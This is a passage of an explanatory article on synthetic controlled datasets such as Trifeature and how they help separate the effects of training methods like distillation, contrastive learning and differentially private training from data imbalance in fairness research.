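# Synthetic controlled datasets such as Trifeature for isolating the effect of a training method on fairness

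## Fairness gaps, training methods and datasets built from known attributes

A synthetic controlled dataset consists of examples generated by a program, so the researcher decides every property of each example. In algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether models treat groups of people evenly, researchers use such datasets to investigate what causes uneven treatment. Suppose a small model treats two groups less evenly than a large one does. The cause could be the data, the model (a small network has less capacity) or the training method, and researchers can rarely separate the three using photographs of real people.

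*What's Left After Distillation?* (Mohammadshahi and Ioannou, 2024) shows how hard it is to isolate the cause of a fairness gap. It compares two image networks, ResNet-50 with 50 layers and ResNet-18 with 18, trained to tell whether a face is smiling using CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities. On a standard measure of how far error rates differ between young and older faces, the large network had a gap of 4.69 percentage points and the small one a gap of 6.11. Both learned from the same photographs, so the data alone can't explain why one gap is bigger. The data may still explain why there is a gap at all, since about 78% of the training faces are labelled "young", and that imbalance may affect a small network more than a large one. When the researchers then trained the small network to imitate the large one, its gap changed again, even though they used the same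 photographs and kept the network the same size.

### Terms

An attribute is a property of an image or person, such as shape, colour or age group, that has labelled values. The target attribute is the one the model learns to predict (smiling, in the example), and the sensitive attribute defines the groups (age). A training method is any choice about how to train a model other than the choice of data, such as how long to train it or whether it learns from labels alone or also from another model. Natural data are photographs or text from the world, with their existing imbalances and correlations. In a balanced dataset, every combination of attribute values is equally common, so no attribute predicts another.

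That last definition is stricter than common usage. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou call CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, two standard sets of object photographs, balanced because each class has about the same number of pictures, even though every other property of the pictures can still vary with the class. They removed photographs from CelebA until half the training faces were smiling. Older faces still made up only 22% of the set, and 47% of them were smiling, compared with 51% of the young faces, so CelebA remained unbalanced by the strict definition. Trifeature, a set of computer-drawn images that vary in shape, texture and colour, meets that definition.

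### Two measures of a gap between groups

Write $Y$ for the true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), $\hat{Y}$ for the model's prediction and $A$ for the group. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is the largest gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions:

$$\text{DPD} = \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

The true labels don't appear in it. The equalized odds difference (EOD) does use them. It takes the between-group gap in the true positive rate (the share of real positives that the model finds) and the gap in the false positive rate (the share of real negatives that it wrongly marks positive), and keeps the larger:

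$$\text{EOD} = \max_{y \in \{0,1\}} \left[ \max_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) - \min_a P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) \right]$$

Here is an invented classifier at work on two groups of 100 people.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real positives | 60 | 40 |
| Real negatives | 40 | 60 |
| Real positives predicted positive | 54 | 32 |
| Real negatives predicted positive | 4 | 9 |
| Rate of positive predictions | 58/100 = 0.58 | 41/100 = 0.41 |
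| True positive rate | 54/60 = 0.90 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 4/40 = 0.10 | 9/60 = 0.15 |

The DPD is 0.58 − 0.41 = 0.17. The true positive rates differ by 0.10 and the false positive rates by 0.05, so the EOD is 0.10.

If a perfect classifier replaces this one, every prediction equals the true label, both groups have a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, and the EOD drops to zero. But the DPD rises to 0.20, because the perfect classifier marks 60 people positive in group 1 and 40 in group 2. This measure of unfairness rises even though no mistakes remain, because a perfect classifier's DPD is the difference between the two groups' base rates, meaning the share of real positives in each group.

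*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) criticizes demographic parity mainly because it can rule out a perfect predictor when groups have different base rates. The paper proposes equalized odds partly because it always permits the perfect predictor. Base rates in real datasets are often far apart. In Adult, a set of census records used to predict who earns more than $50,000, 31% of men and 11% of women are high earners, according to *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025). A model that classified everyone correctly would have a DPD of about 0.20.

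DPD is still suitable in two situations, according to *Common fairness metrics*, a guide to the Fairlearn software toolkit for measuring fairness. One is when the data misdescribe the world, and the other is when the data accurately describe an unjust world. Using EOD means assuming the labels are correct, which is a large assumption if they come from biased decisions. The two measures should disagree much less on data where the base rates are equal by design, though they can still differ somewhat because a test set may not match the design's exact proportions. The large network that Mohammadshahi and Ioannou trained on Trifeature classified every test image correctly and had an EOD of 0.00 with respect to colour, yet its DPD was 3.64 points. Since the model made no errors, that DPD must come from the mix of test images.

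Both measures also depend only on the groups with the highest and lowest rates. With three or more groups, a group in the middle can gain or lose without changing either measure, and one tiny group can determine the result. Fairlearn's worked example has 18 cases in three groups and an EOD of 1.0, the worst possible value, and one of the false positive rates behind that figure is based on a single person.

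A summary fairness number doesn't show whether results improved or worsened for each group. *Distilling Foundation Models for Agentic What-If Reasoning* (2026) uses the Adult dataset to compare a large model with a smaller one trained to imitate it. The smaller model was slightly more even between the sexes, with an EOD of 0.080 against 0.093, but less even between racial groups, with 0.490 against 0.431. The racial gap widened even though the true positive rate rose in every racial group, because it rose more in some groups than in others.

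### Evenness between individuals and between classes

Group measures can miss unfairness towards individuals. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) instead proposed individual fairness, which requires that two people who are similar for the purposes of the task get similar outcomes. Formally, for every pair of people, the distance between their outcomes may not exceed the distance $d$ between the people themselves. What counts as fair then depends on $d$, and Dwork and colleagues consider justifying a choice of $d$ one of the hardest parts of their proposal.

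Mohammadshahi and Ioannou turned this rule into a score by averaging over pairs of inputs:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{|f(x) - f(x')|}{d(x, x')}\right]$$

If a model gives two faces smiling probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and the distance $d$ between the faces is 0.5, that pair contributes 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. Lower values are fairer. The distance is derived from the cosine similarity between the images' representations in a pretrained network, so the score depends on which images that network represents as similar. An average is also weaker than Dwork's rule, since a few badly treated pairs can have little effect on it. A model that gives every face the same probability gets a perfect score of zero, so the score is of little use without the model's accuracy.

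A model has class bias when its accuracy is uneven across the classes it predicts, for example when it recognises trucks better than cats. The classes need not involve groups of people. To see whether a training method changes class bias, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou divide the accuracy on each class by the overall accuracy and compare that ratio between two models. If overall accuracy falls from 90% to 81% and accuracy on cats falls from 80% to 72%, the ratio stays at 0.89 because both have fallen in proportion. If accuracy on cats falls to 60% instead, the ratio drops to 0.74. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou train each model five times from different random starting points and count a class as affected when a t-test on the ratios gives a p-value of 0.05 or less. If the training method had no effect, about five classes in a hundred would still meet that threshold by chance.

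### Distillation

The fairness work on Trifeature centres on distillation, which trains a small model, the student, to match the output probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) introduced the method under that name, building on earlier work on compressing many models into one. Its uses now include computer vision, language, scientific modelling and the deployment of large general-purpose models (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026, *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*).

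The teacher's probabilities contain more information than the label. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a photograph is labelled "cat", and the teacher gives 0.72 to cat, 0.20 to fox, 0.06 to dog and 0.02 to rabbit. A student trained on these probabilities also learns that this cat looks somewhat like a fox. In an early test on handwritten digits by Hinton and colleagues, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one trained only on labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities.

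The student usually learns from both sources at once, and the quantity that training minimises is a weighted sum:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{teacher}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{labels}}$$

The label term is the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct class. The teacher term sums the same quantity over all classes, weighting each by the teacher's probability for it, so it is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou set $\alpha$ to 0.8, which gives the teacher term most of the weight. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026), a study of small language models, weights the two terms equally.

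One obstacle remains. A well-trained teacher is often so confident that its probabilities hardly differ from the label. Distillation gets round this with a temperature $T$, which divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ before they become probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

For raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, the formula gives the following probabilities.

| Temperature | First class | Second class | Third class |
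|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| 40 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

At temperature 1, the student learns little beyond which class is most probable. At 5, the other classes also have substantial probabilities. At 40, the three probabilities are nearly equal, and the student can learn almost nothing from them. Raising the temperature narrows the gaps between the probabilities without changing the order of the classes.

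During training, the teacher and student use the same raised temperature $T$ in the teacher term. Afterwards, the student returns to a temperature of 1. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher term's gradients roughly as $1/T^2$, so Hinton and colleagues multiply that term by $T^2$. Without this correction, raising the temperature would also weaken the distillation, and either change could explain a difference in the results.

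A distilled student differs from its teacher in both size and training, so either could explain a fairness gap between them, such as the racial gap on Adult above or the finding in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) that students end up more biased than their teachers. A cleaner baseline for measuring distillation's effect on fairness is the same small model trained on the labels alone, without distillation. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou include this baseline, and so does *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*.

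### How data can cause a gap

Even with the right baseline, a fairness gap may come from the data, and the training method may only narrow or widen it. Data can create such a gap in at least four ways.

- **Unequal group sizes.** A group with few training examples gives the model less to learn from.
- **Correlation between group and label.** If smiles are more common among young faces, signs of youth become evidence for a smile, and the model will tend to miss smiles on older faces.
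- **Faulty labels.** Whoever or whatever produces the labels may get them wrong more often for one group, as when doctors underdiagnose patients who have poor access to care.
- **Unequal difficulty.** The target can be harder to recognise in one group even with plenty of correct examples.

Group size gets the most attention, probably more than it deserves. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, retrained models on datasets in which one group's share ranged from 0% to 100%. For a chest X-ray model, accuracy on old patients was the same whether or not the retraining set contained any. For a skin-lesion model, leaving out all images from one source reduced accuracy on that source by almost 10%. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged seven datasets and likewise found that shrinking a disadvantaged group did less harm than the literature suggests, while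 faulty labels did more.

The harm from faulty labels depends on how easily a model can identify a patient's group from the image. In *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases for Fair and Robust Image Analysis*, Jones and Glocker (2025) relabelled a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy in medical image datasets. When a classifier had trouble identifying a patient's group, accuracy did not fall significantly for either group. The model learned one rule for both groups, and the other group's correct labels kept that rule roughly right. In chest X-rays, which reveal sex and race very clearly, the model could learn a separate, wrong rule for the mislabelled group, and that group lost accuracy.

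So "the data" and "the model" aren't fully separate suspects in natural data. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, state the condition under which they do come apart. Split an image into the features that the target produces, $X_Z$, and the features that reveal the group, $X_A$. The dataset is free of bias if the group features add nothing to the prediction once the target features are known:

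$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A) = P(Y \mid X_Z)$$

If a model trained on such data still performs worse for one group, Jones and colleagues attribute the gap to the model and its training. A balanced dataset drawn by a program mostly meets this condition. The groups are the same size, group and label are uncorrelated, and the labels are correct because the program that draws each image also records its label. The groups may still differ in difficulty, since equal counts don't guarantee that a shape is as easy to recognise in one colour or texture as in another.

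## How Trifeature is built and what it was made to study

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, introduced Trifeature to study which attributes of an image a neural network learns to represent. A network could recognise a lemon by its colour, outline or peel texture. In photographs these usually occur together, so high accuracy doesn't reveal which of them the network learned. In a synthetic dataset, researchers can vary them separately. Hermann and Lampinen mention fair decisions as one reason to study this, but they didn't compare how a model treats different groups. In 2024, Mohammadshahi and Ioannou used Trifeature to study fairness, treating colour or texture as a sensitive attribute.

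### How the program draws the images

The program makes each image in four steps.

1. It draws one of ten shapes, such as a triangle, square or circle, inside a square 128 pixels wide.
2. It rotates the square by a random angle between −45 and 45 degrees.
3. It places the square at a random position in an image 224 pixels wide, keeping the whole shape inside the frame.
4. It gives the shape one of ten textures, such as stripes or a grid, at a separate random angle, and one of ten colours.

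Trifeature combines ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours in all 1,000 possible ways. It contains 100 images of each combination, 100,000 in total. The shape's angle and position vary across these images, so a network can't identify a triangle by checking a fixed set of pixels.

The three attributes differ in how much of the image a network needs to identify them. Hermann and Lampinen designed the textures to be distinguishable from a patch of at most 10 by 10 pixels. Colour requires even less, while shape requires following an outline that can span more than a hundred pixels.

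Hermann and Lampinen trained on small samples from this pool. In the uncorrelated version, the training set has 3,430 images and the validation set has 3,570, with ten images for each combination of colour, shape and texture. Suppose colour is the target attribute. The training images use seven of the ten colours, seven of the shapes and seven of the textures, which makes 343 combinations. The validation images have the same seven colours, but each has a shape or texture missing from training, which makes 7 × (100 − 49) = 357 combinations. A network that had learned "red triangle" and "red square" separately would fail this test, because it has to recognise red on shapes or textures it has never seen. The researchers repeated the procedure with five different choices of held-out values.

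The training set is strictly balanced, at least within the seven values. The validation set isn't quite balanced, because an image with a familiar shape always has an unfamiliar texture. But colour still predicts neither shape nor texture there, which is what matters when colour is the target.

For the correlated versions, Hermann and Lampinen gave each value of one attribute a randomly chosen partner among the values of another. Triangles might go with red and trapezoids with orange. They then fixed the probability $p$ that an image shows the partner:

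$$P(\text{colour} = \text{partner of } s \mid \text{shape} = s) = p$$

With $p = 0.5$, half of the triangles are red and the rest are spread evenly over the other colours. With $p = 1$, every triangle is red, so a network can identify the shape from colour alone. With $p = 0.1$, all ten colours are equally common among triangles, and the attributes are uncorrelated. Because the researchers set $p$, they know exactly how strong the bias in a correlated Trifeature set is. Each training set had 4,900 images. The researchers gave the validation set the same correlation as the training set because the two often come from the same source in practice.

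### What a network represents before and after training

The experiments used ResNet-50 and an older image network, AlexNet. Hermann and Lampinen trained a network to classify one attribute, froze it, and then tried to read all three attributes from its internal activations. The reader, or decoder, was a single linear layer that turns the activations $h$ into a probability for each value of an attribute:

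$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

Only the weights $W$ and $b$ change while the decoder trains. An attribute's decodability is the accuracy of its decoder. A linear decoder succeeds only if the network has already put the attribute in a form that is easy to read. A more powerful decoder could compute the shape from raw pixels, so its high accuracy would reveal little about the network. The decoders always trained on uncorrelated images, even when the network had trained on correlated ones, because otherwise a decoder for shape could have succeeded by detecting colour.

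The baseline was the same network with random weights, before any training. A decoder could still identify all three attributes at above the chance level of 14.3% (one in seven). It did best on colour, followed by shape and then texture, and it identified colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. A network with random weights still passes on a scrambled version of its input, and colour evidently survives the scrambling better than shape or texture does.

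Compared with the untrained network, training made the target attribute easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already 100%, and made the other two harder to decode. Hermann and Lampinen call these changes enhancement and suppression. Suppression was partial, since the other two attributes could still be decoded with above-chance accuracy. The pattern was the same on a second dataset, in which small copies of one letter form the outline of a larger letter.

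A network trained to recognise shapes only partly suppresses colour. A decoder can still recover some colour information from its activations, even though colour is useless for the task. This matters for fairness work on balanced data because a network's activations can still encode group membership when group and label are uncorrelated, though this doesn't prove that the network uses that information.

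The next experiment used the correlated sets with $p = 1$, where two attributes each predict the label perfectly. A network could learn both, but after training one was always far more decodable than the other. When shape and colour both predicted the label, colour was almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet's activations and shape much less so. In two of the three layers tested, shape was less decodable than it had been before training. When shape and texture both predicted the label, shape was more decodable. In ResNet-50, the same attribute was more decodable in each pair.

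In each case, the dominant attribute was the one that was easier to decode before training. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that one could predict what a network will learn, using little compute, by examining it before training. The evidence from Trifeature covers only two pairs of attributes, because they didn't test colour against texture. The result held for two networks on both pairs, which is encouraging, but both networks started with the same order of decodability.

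Hermann and Lampinen also tested cases where the second attribute predicts the label only some of the time. For matching probabilities from 0.1 up to quite high values, the network's representation of the correlated attribute stayed at or below its untrained level, by roughly the same amount throughout. It rose slightly above that level only at 0.9. Training enhanced the target attribute at every correlation strength. Hermann and Lampinen had expected the network to represent colour more strongly as the correlation between colour and shape grew, but this mostly didn't happen.

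This result is narrow because the target attribute predicted the label perfectly, so a partly reliable clue from the other attribute added nothing. In a photograph of a face, no single visible property determines whether the person is smiling, so a correlated clue can improve the prediction.

Difficulty also affected how much two training runs differed. Hermann and Lampinen measured how far apart each network placed every pair of images, then correlated the distances from two networks. The correlation was 0.62 for two networks trained on shape, about the same as for two untrained networks, but only 0.41 for two trained on texture. Networks trained in the same way can organise the same images quite differently, so a study that compares training methods on a hard attribute needs repeated runs.

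All of these results are for whole attributes, so they don't show whether a triangle is harder to recognise in blue than in red. That matters when colours represent groups.

### Easy features against reliable ones

In the image experiments, at least one attribute always predicted the label perfectly. Hermann and Lampinen studied the case where none does in a separate experiment, which used lists of 32 zeros and ones instead of images. The first 16 digits contained an easy feature, which a weighted sum of the digits can extract. The other 16 contained a hard feature, which depends on whether exactly one of two particular digits is a 1. Neither of those two digits is informative alone, so a network has to combine them.

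The program separately set each feature's reliability, meaning how often the feature agreed with the label. The hard feature agreed 90% of the time, while the easy one's agreement ranged from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 100%. The researchers trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples, then tested its reliance on each feature by making the other one uninformative.

When the easy feature was unreliable, the network used the hard one. As the easy feature became more reliable, the network switched to it before it was as reliable as the hard one. With reliabilities of 0.8 for the easy feature and 0.9 for the hard one, the network already relied more on the easy feature.

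Following the easy feature is a poor choice because it is right only 80% of the time, while the hard feature is right 90% of the time. The two features' errors are independent, so the hard feature is right and the easy one wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The best strategy is always to follow the hard feature, since it is more likely to be right when the two disagree.

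The decoders could read the easy feature from inside the network fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. More powerful, nonlinear decoders did little better. Individual input values from the hard half were still readable with about 80% accuracy, so the network had kept much of the raw information without combining it.

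The order of learning is a likely explanation. In one set of runs, the easy feature had a reliability of only 0.65. Before training, a decoder could already read it with about 75% accuracy, while the hard feature was at the chance level of 50%. The network learned the easy feature first, and its use of that feature declined, though not to zero, as it learned the hard one. Stopping training early would have produced a network that relied on the less reliable feature, so in this set-up the length of training alone can change which feature a network uses.

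The figures of 0.8 and 0.9 shouldn't be applied to Trifeature, because they come from a small network, few examples and a rather artificial hard feature. But they do show that a network can underuse the better of two clues for a reason other than imbalanced data.

### Training without labels

Later researchers used Trifeature to study contrastive learning, which trains a network without labels. The method makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it in two ways. It then trains the network to give the two copies similar representations and to give other images different ones. If $s^+$ is the similarity between the two copies and $s_i^-$ the similarity to the $i$-th other image, the loss is

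$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{s^+/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s_i^-/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ does the same arithmetic as in distillation, except that it divides similarities between images instead of scores for classes.

Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2024), in *Learning the Unlearned*, trained ResNet-18 on Trifeature with two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2. Both use the loss above. MoCo-v2 also keeps a queue of earlier images to compare against and a slowly updated copy of the network. They then trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the network's features, where chance accuracy was 10%.

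| Attribute | SimCLR | MoCo-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100% | 100% |
| Texture | 92% | 99% |
| Shape | 44% | 85% |

In the supervised experiments, models represented shape better than texture. Here SimCLR represented texture better than shape and missed much of the shape information. Zhang and colleagues call this feature suppression, meaning that a model fails to represent one useful attribute because it relies on another. They judge it by comparing how well the model represents each attribute, whereas Hermann and Lampinen compared the representation of each attribute with that in an untrained network.

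The reversed order suggests that the training method affects what a network learns, but the two studies also used different networks and different samples of images. The comparison within the table is cleaner because SimCLR and MoCo-v2 were used with the same type of network and the same dataset. Their accuracy on shape still differed by 41 percentage points.

Cropping is one plausible reason shape does badly. Two crops of a striped triangle both contain stripes, but one may show a corner and the other only an edge. A network can then match the crops more easily by texture than by shape.

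Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) had earlier formally defined feature suppression in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* A network completely suppresses shape if the representations of all images with a given shape have the same distribution whichever shape is chosen. It distinguishes shape if the distributions for different shapes don't overlap at all. Most real networks fall in between, including the one with 44% accuracy above.

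Robinson and colleagues also proved that minimising the contrastive loss doesn't determine whether a network represents an attribute or ignores it. The loss is lower when a network keeps copies of the same image together and spreads different images out evenly. If one attribute varies enough to spread the images out by itself, a network can reach the lowest possible loss whether it represents or ignores another attribute. The proof assumes attributes that vary continuously and an unlimited supply of comparison images. Trifeature has only ten colours, so colour alone can't separate all its images, and the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

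Robinson and colleagues trained 33 networks on Trifeature with different settings. Those with a lower contrastive loss tended to make fewer errors on colour but more on shape and texture. Picking the network with the lowest loss would therefore have tended to give one that was worse at recognising shapes.

At a high temperature, the networks represented colour well but shape and texture badly. Lowering the temperature made them represent shape and texture better and colour worse. A low temperature puts more weight on the comparison images that most resemble the original. If a network has so far learned mainly colour, those are images of the same colour. Colour can't separate them, so the network must learn texture or shape to do so, and training does less to preserve colour. The networks represented texture better than shape at every temperature setting.

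This trade-off isn't unavoidable. Robinson and colleagues found a way to improve all three attributes at once, which they call implicit feature modification. It subtracts a small amount $\varepsilon$ from the similarity between the two copies and adds the same amount to the similarities with other images:

$$s^+ \rightarrow s^+ - \varepsilon, \qquad s_i^- \rightarrow s_i^- + \varepsilon$$

This makes the task harder, as if the network had lost part of what it was using to tell the images apart. Training on the average of the ordinary loss and the harder one raised accuracy on colour, texture and shape at all three temperatures tested. The dataset and the type of network stayed the same, so the improvement came from the change in the loss.

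### Pairs of images

Researchers began adapting Trifeature in 2024 to study multimodal learning, in which a model combines two sources of information, such as a picture and a caption. In *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024) used two Trifeature images as the two sources, which let them choose what the images had in common. They used these pairs to test three abilities.

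- **Redundancy.** Both images have the same shape, and the model's representation should reveal it.
- **Uniqueness.** Each image has its own texture, which the other image can't supply.
- **Synergy.** A secret list pairs each texture with a colour, for example stripes with red. The task is to tell whether the texture of the first image and the colour of the second match the list. Neither image is enough to answer this alone.

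For the synergy test, every training pair follows the list. This is a bias built into the data on purpose, but here the researchers want the model to learn it.

Dufumier and colleagues also split the data differently. They used 800 of the 1,000 combinations for training and kept 200 for testing. They rendered each training combination three times instead of 100, which gave 2,400 images and 5.76 million possible pairs, of which they used 10,000. Their test had 4,096 pairs. This is an easier test of generalisation than the original, in which Hermann and Lampinen held out entire shapes and textures. With the new split, a network tested on an unfamiliar combination, such as a green striped circle, can have seen green, stripes and circles during training.

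The new split is also no longer strictly balanced, because 200 combinations never occur in the training images. Unless the researcher picks those 200 carefully, some shapes will be slightly more common in some colours than in others. This imbalance hardly matters for a test of synergy, but it would matter in a fairness study that relies on balanced data.

Two later methods, *InfMasking* (Wen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) and *SynCo* (Yarici and AlRegib, 2026), kept this design and aimed to improve synergy, where earlier methods were weakest. The table gives accuracies in percent from the *SynCo* comparison, which took its figures for Cross, Cross+Self and FactorCL from earlier work by Dufumier and colleagues.

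| Method | Synergy (texture and colour) | Uniqueness (texture) | Redundancy (shape) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Cross | 50.0 | 11.6 | 100.0 |
| Cross+Self | 50.0 | 86.9 | 99.7 |
| FactorCL | 46.5 | 62.5 | 99.8 |
| CoMM | 71.6 | 86.6 | 99.9 |
| InfMasking | 76.1 | 89.1 | 99.9 |
| SynCo | 77.6 | 90.2 | 99.9 |

Comparing Cross with Cross+Self is the most useful way to see the effect of the training method. Cross trains a network to give the two images in a pair similar representations. Since the images reliably share only shape, the network learns shape perfectly and loses texture almost completely. Under SimCLR, accuracy on shape fell instead. Cross+Self also trains the network to match altered copies of each image, which raises accuracy on texture from 11.6% to 86.9%. Both methods used pairs built the same way, so the data can't explain the increase.

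CoMM, from Dufumier and colleagues, merges the two images into one representation and applies the contrastive loss to altered versions of the pair. It was the first of these methods to do better than chance on synergy. InfMasking hides most of each image's features before merging them and trains the result to resemble the representation merged from all the features. SynCo predicts the merged representation from the two images separately, subtracts that prediction, and applies an extra contrastive loss to the remainder.

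In Yarici and AlRegib's comparison, SynCo beats InfMasking on synergy by only 1.5 percentage points, averaged over five runs. Wen and colleagues measured 77.0% for InfMasking in their own tests, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs, so the two methods may be about equally good. The gap between either method and Cross is far too large to be due to chance.

Small choices within one method can have large effects too. When Dufumier and colleagues stopped cropping the first image in each pair, CoMM's accuracy on that image's texture dropped from 84% to 26%, while its accuracy on the shared shape fell only from 99.9% to 89%. This fits the idea that cropping pushes a network towards learning texture. Wen and colleagues made the same change to InfMasking and saw texture accuracy fall from 90% to 58%, so the size of the effect depends on the rest of the training method.

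"Trifeature" now refers more to a recipe for generating images than to one fixed dataset. Robinson and colleagues used images 128 pixels wide instead of 224, and the multimodal studies generated new images with only three versions of each training combination. Two papers can therefore report Trifeature results from models trained on different images, with different values or combinations held out. The networks have changed much less. The newest of these results, from the main Trifeature experiments of Yarici and AlRegib in September 2026, still use AlexNet, a type of network from 2012, to process the images.

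## The case for balanced synthetic data

Balanced data let researchers test how a training method affects a fairness gap when the data favour no group. If they train the same network on the same unbalanced photographs with two methods, and the gaps still differ after enough runs to rule out luck, the method caused the difference on those photographs. But the method might not have the same effect on balanced data. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou give roughly this reason for using Trifeature, which they wanted for "a focused study on the direct effects of distillation".

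### Effects that need an imbalance and effects that don't

Suppose researchers want to know whether a new training method makes a model treat groups less evenly. They train four models on equal numbers of images and measure each model's EOD on the same balanced test set. These gaps are invented and given in percentage points.

| | Balanced training data | Imbalanced training data |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline method | 2 | 6 |
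| New method | 3 | 11 |
| Change | +1 | +5 |

On the imbalanced data, the new method widens the gap by 5 points. On the balanced data it widens it by only 1 point, which is the method's own effect. The other 4 points are its interaction with the imbalance. If $G$ is the gap,

$$\text{own effect} = G_{\text{new, bal}} - G_{\text{base, bal}} = 3 - 2 = 1$$

$$\text{interaction} = (G_{\text{new, imb}} - G_{\text{base, imb}}) - (G_{\text{new, bal}} - G_{\text{base, bal}}) = 5 - 1 = 4$$

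A different method might also widen the gap from 6 to 11 points on the imbalanced data, but widen it from 2 to 7 on the balanced data. Its own effect would be 5 points and its interaction zero. Researchers who had only the imbalanced photographs would see the same 5-point increase for both methods. But collecting more balanced data would remove most of the harm done by the first method and none of the harm done by the second.

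A study that uses only Trifeature fills in only the left-hand column. If a method changes the gap there, it can do so without unequal group sizes or a correlation between group and label. If the gap stays the same, the method could still do harm on imbalanced data.

The split also depends on whether changes in the gap are measured by subtraction or by ratio. If a method doubles every gap, from 2 to 4 points on balanced data and from 6 to 12 on imbalanced data, the interaction is 4 points by subtraction, but there is none by ratio. Researchers need to state which scale they use.

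Data can be imbalanced in many ways. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) describes experiments that added several kinds of bias to real data. An algorithm that was fair under some of these biases became unfair under others. A dataset without those biases provides a common baseline for these comparisons. *FairSelect* (2026), an evaluation of fairness techniques for clinical prediction, uses a similar design, with one synthetic dataset that has no dominant bias and others that each isolate one source of bias.

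### Private training as a real example

Researchers have spent several years on this question for differentially private training, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. In ordinary training, each example contributes a gradient, which indicates how to change the model's weights to reduce its error on that example. Private training shortens any gradient $g$ that is longer than a limit $C$, then adds random noise:

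$$\text{clip}(g) = \frac{g}{\max(1, \lVert g \rVert / C)}$$

If gradients are limited to a length of 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its length and one of length 0.5 stays the same. A group whose examples produce long gradients therefore loses more of its influence on the model. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025), the researchers who first reported the resulting unequal loss of accuracy, in 2019, thought group imbalance was a main cause. Because a model fits a rare group less well, the group's gradients are longer.

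Farrand, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2020), in *Neither Private Nor Fair*, tested this with a larger version of the two-by-two table. They trained ResNet-18 to recognise smiles on sets of 30,000 CelebA photographs, half of them smiling. Men made up 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 20% or 30% of each set, and they trained the model either with no privacy or at one of three privacy levels. With 30% men, the two looser privacy levels each added about 5 percentage points to the accuracy gap between women and men. With 0.1% men, they added 19 and 52 points. Varying the share of men between 1% and 30% made little difference.

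That flat stretch suggests that part of the effect may not depend on imbalance. But Farrand and colleagues couldn't test this directly because they had no set with equal numbers of men and women. Demelius and colleagues list Farrand's study among those that found the effect with balanced groups, although its most even set was 70% female. Another study on that list is more relevant because it found that even an overrepresented group can lose more accuracy if it has larger gradients.

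There is now a theoretical reason to expect an effect without imbalance. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analysed a small image network and found three sources of unequal harm from private training: data imbalance, clipping, and differences in how strong each group's useful features are. They derived an upper limit on the error that privacy adds for each group. If the noise and the clipping limit stay fixed, their formula simplifies to

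$$\text{limit on added error} \propto \frac{1}{\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{k}{u}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ is the group's share of the data, $u$ is the strength of its features and $k$ is the size of the irrelevant background in each image. In Xu and Chen's synthetic data, $k$ is 2. For two groups with equal shares and feature strengths of 4 and 2, the expression in brackets is 1.5 and 2, so the limit is a third higher for the group with weaker features. An upper limit needn't match the actual error, but balancing the groups clearly doesn't make their limits equal.

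Xu and Chen's experiment with this data used four groups with feature strengths of 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.5, which made up 44%, 22%, 22% and 11% of the examples. The groups with weaker features did worse, and the differences grew as the noise increased. But the group with the strongest features was also the largest and the one with the weakest was the smallest, so either feature strength or group size could be responsible. Repeating the experiment with four groups of equal size would show how much of the difference remains.

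Balanced data don't settle every question about a method. Demelius and colleagues' results varied between datasets and measures. On Adult, for example, private training widened the gap between the sexes in accuracy but not in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks positives above negatives. The researchers also tried up to 384 combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, on each dataset. Tuning didn't reliably remove the unfairness, though it could improve the trade-off with accuracy. Earlier work, by contrast, had suggested that private training is unfair mainly when researchers reuse settings that suit ordinary training. Because tuning can change the results, a two-by-two table shows the effect of a new method only with the settings used.

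### Other advantages of drawing the data

Researchers can balance a set of photographs by discarding some until groups and labels are even. A program that draws images adds three things that are hard to get from photographs.

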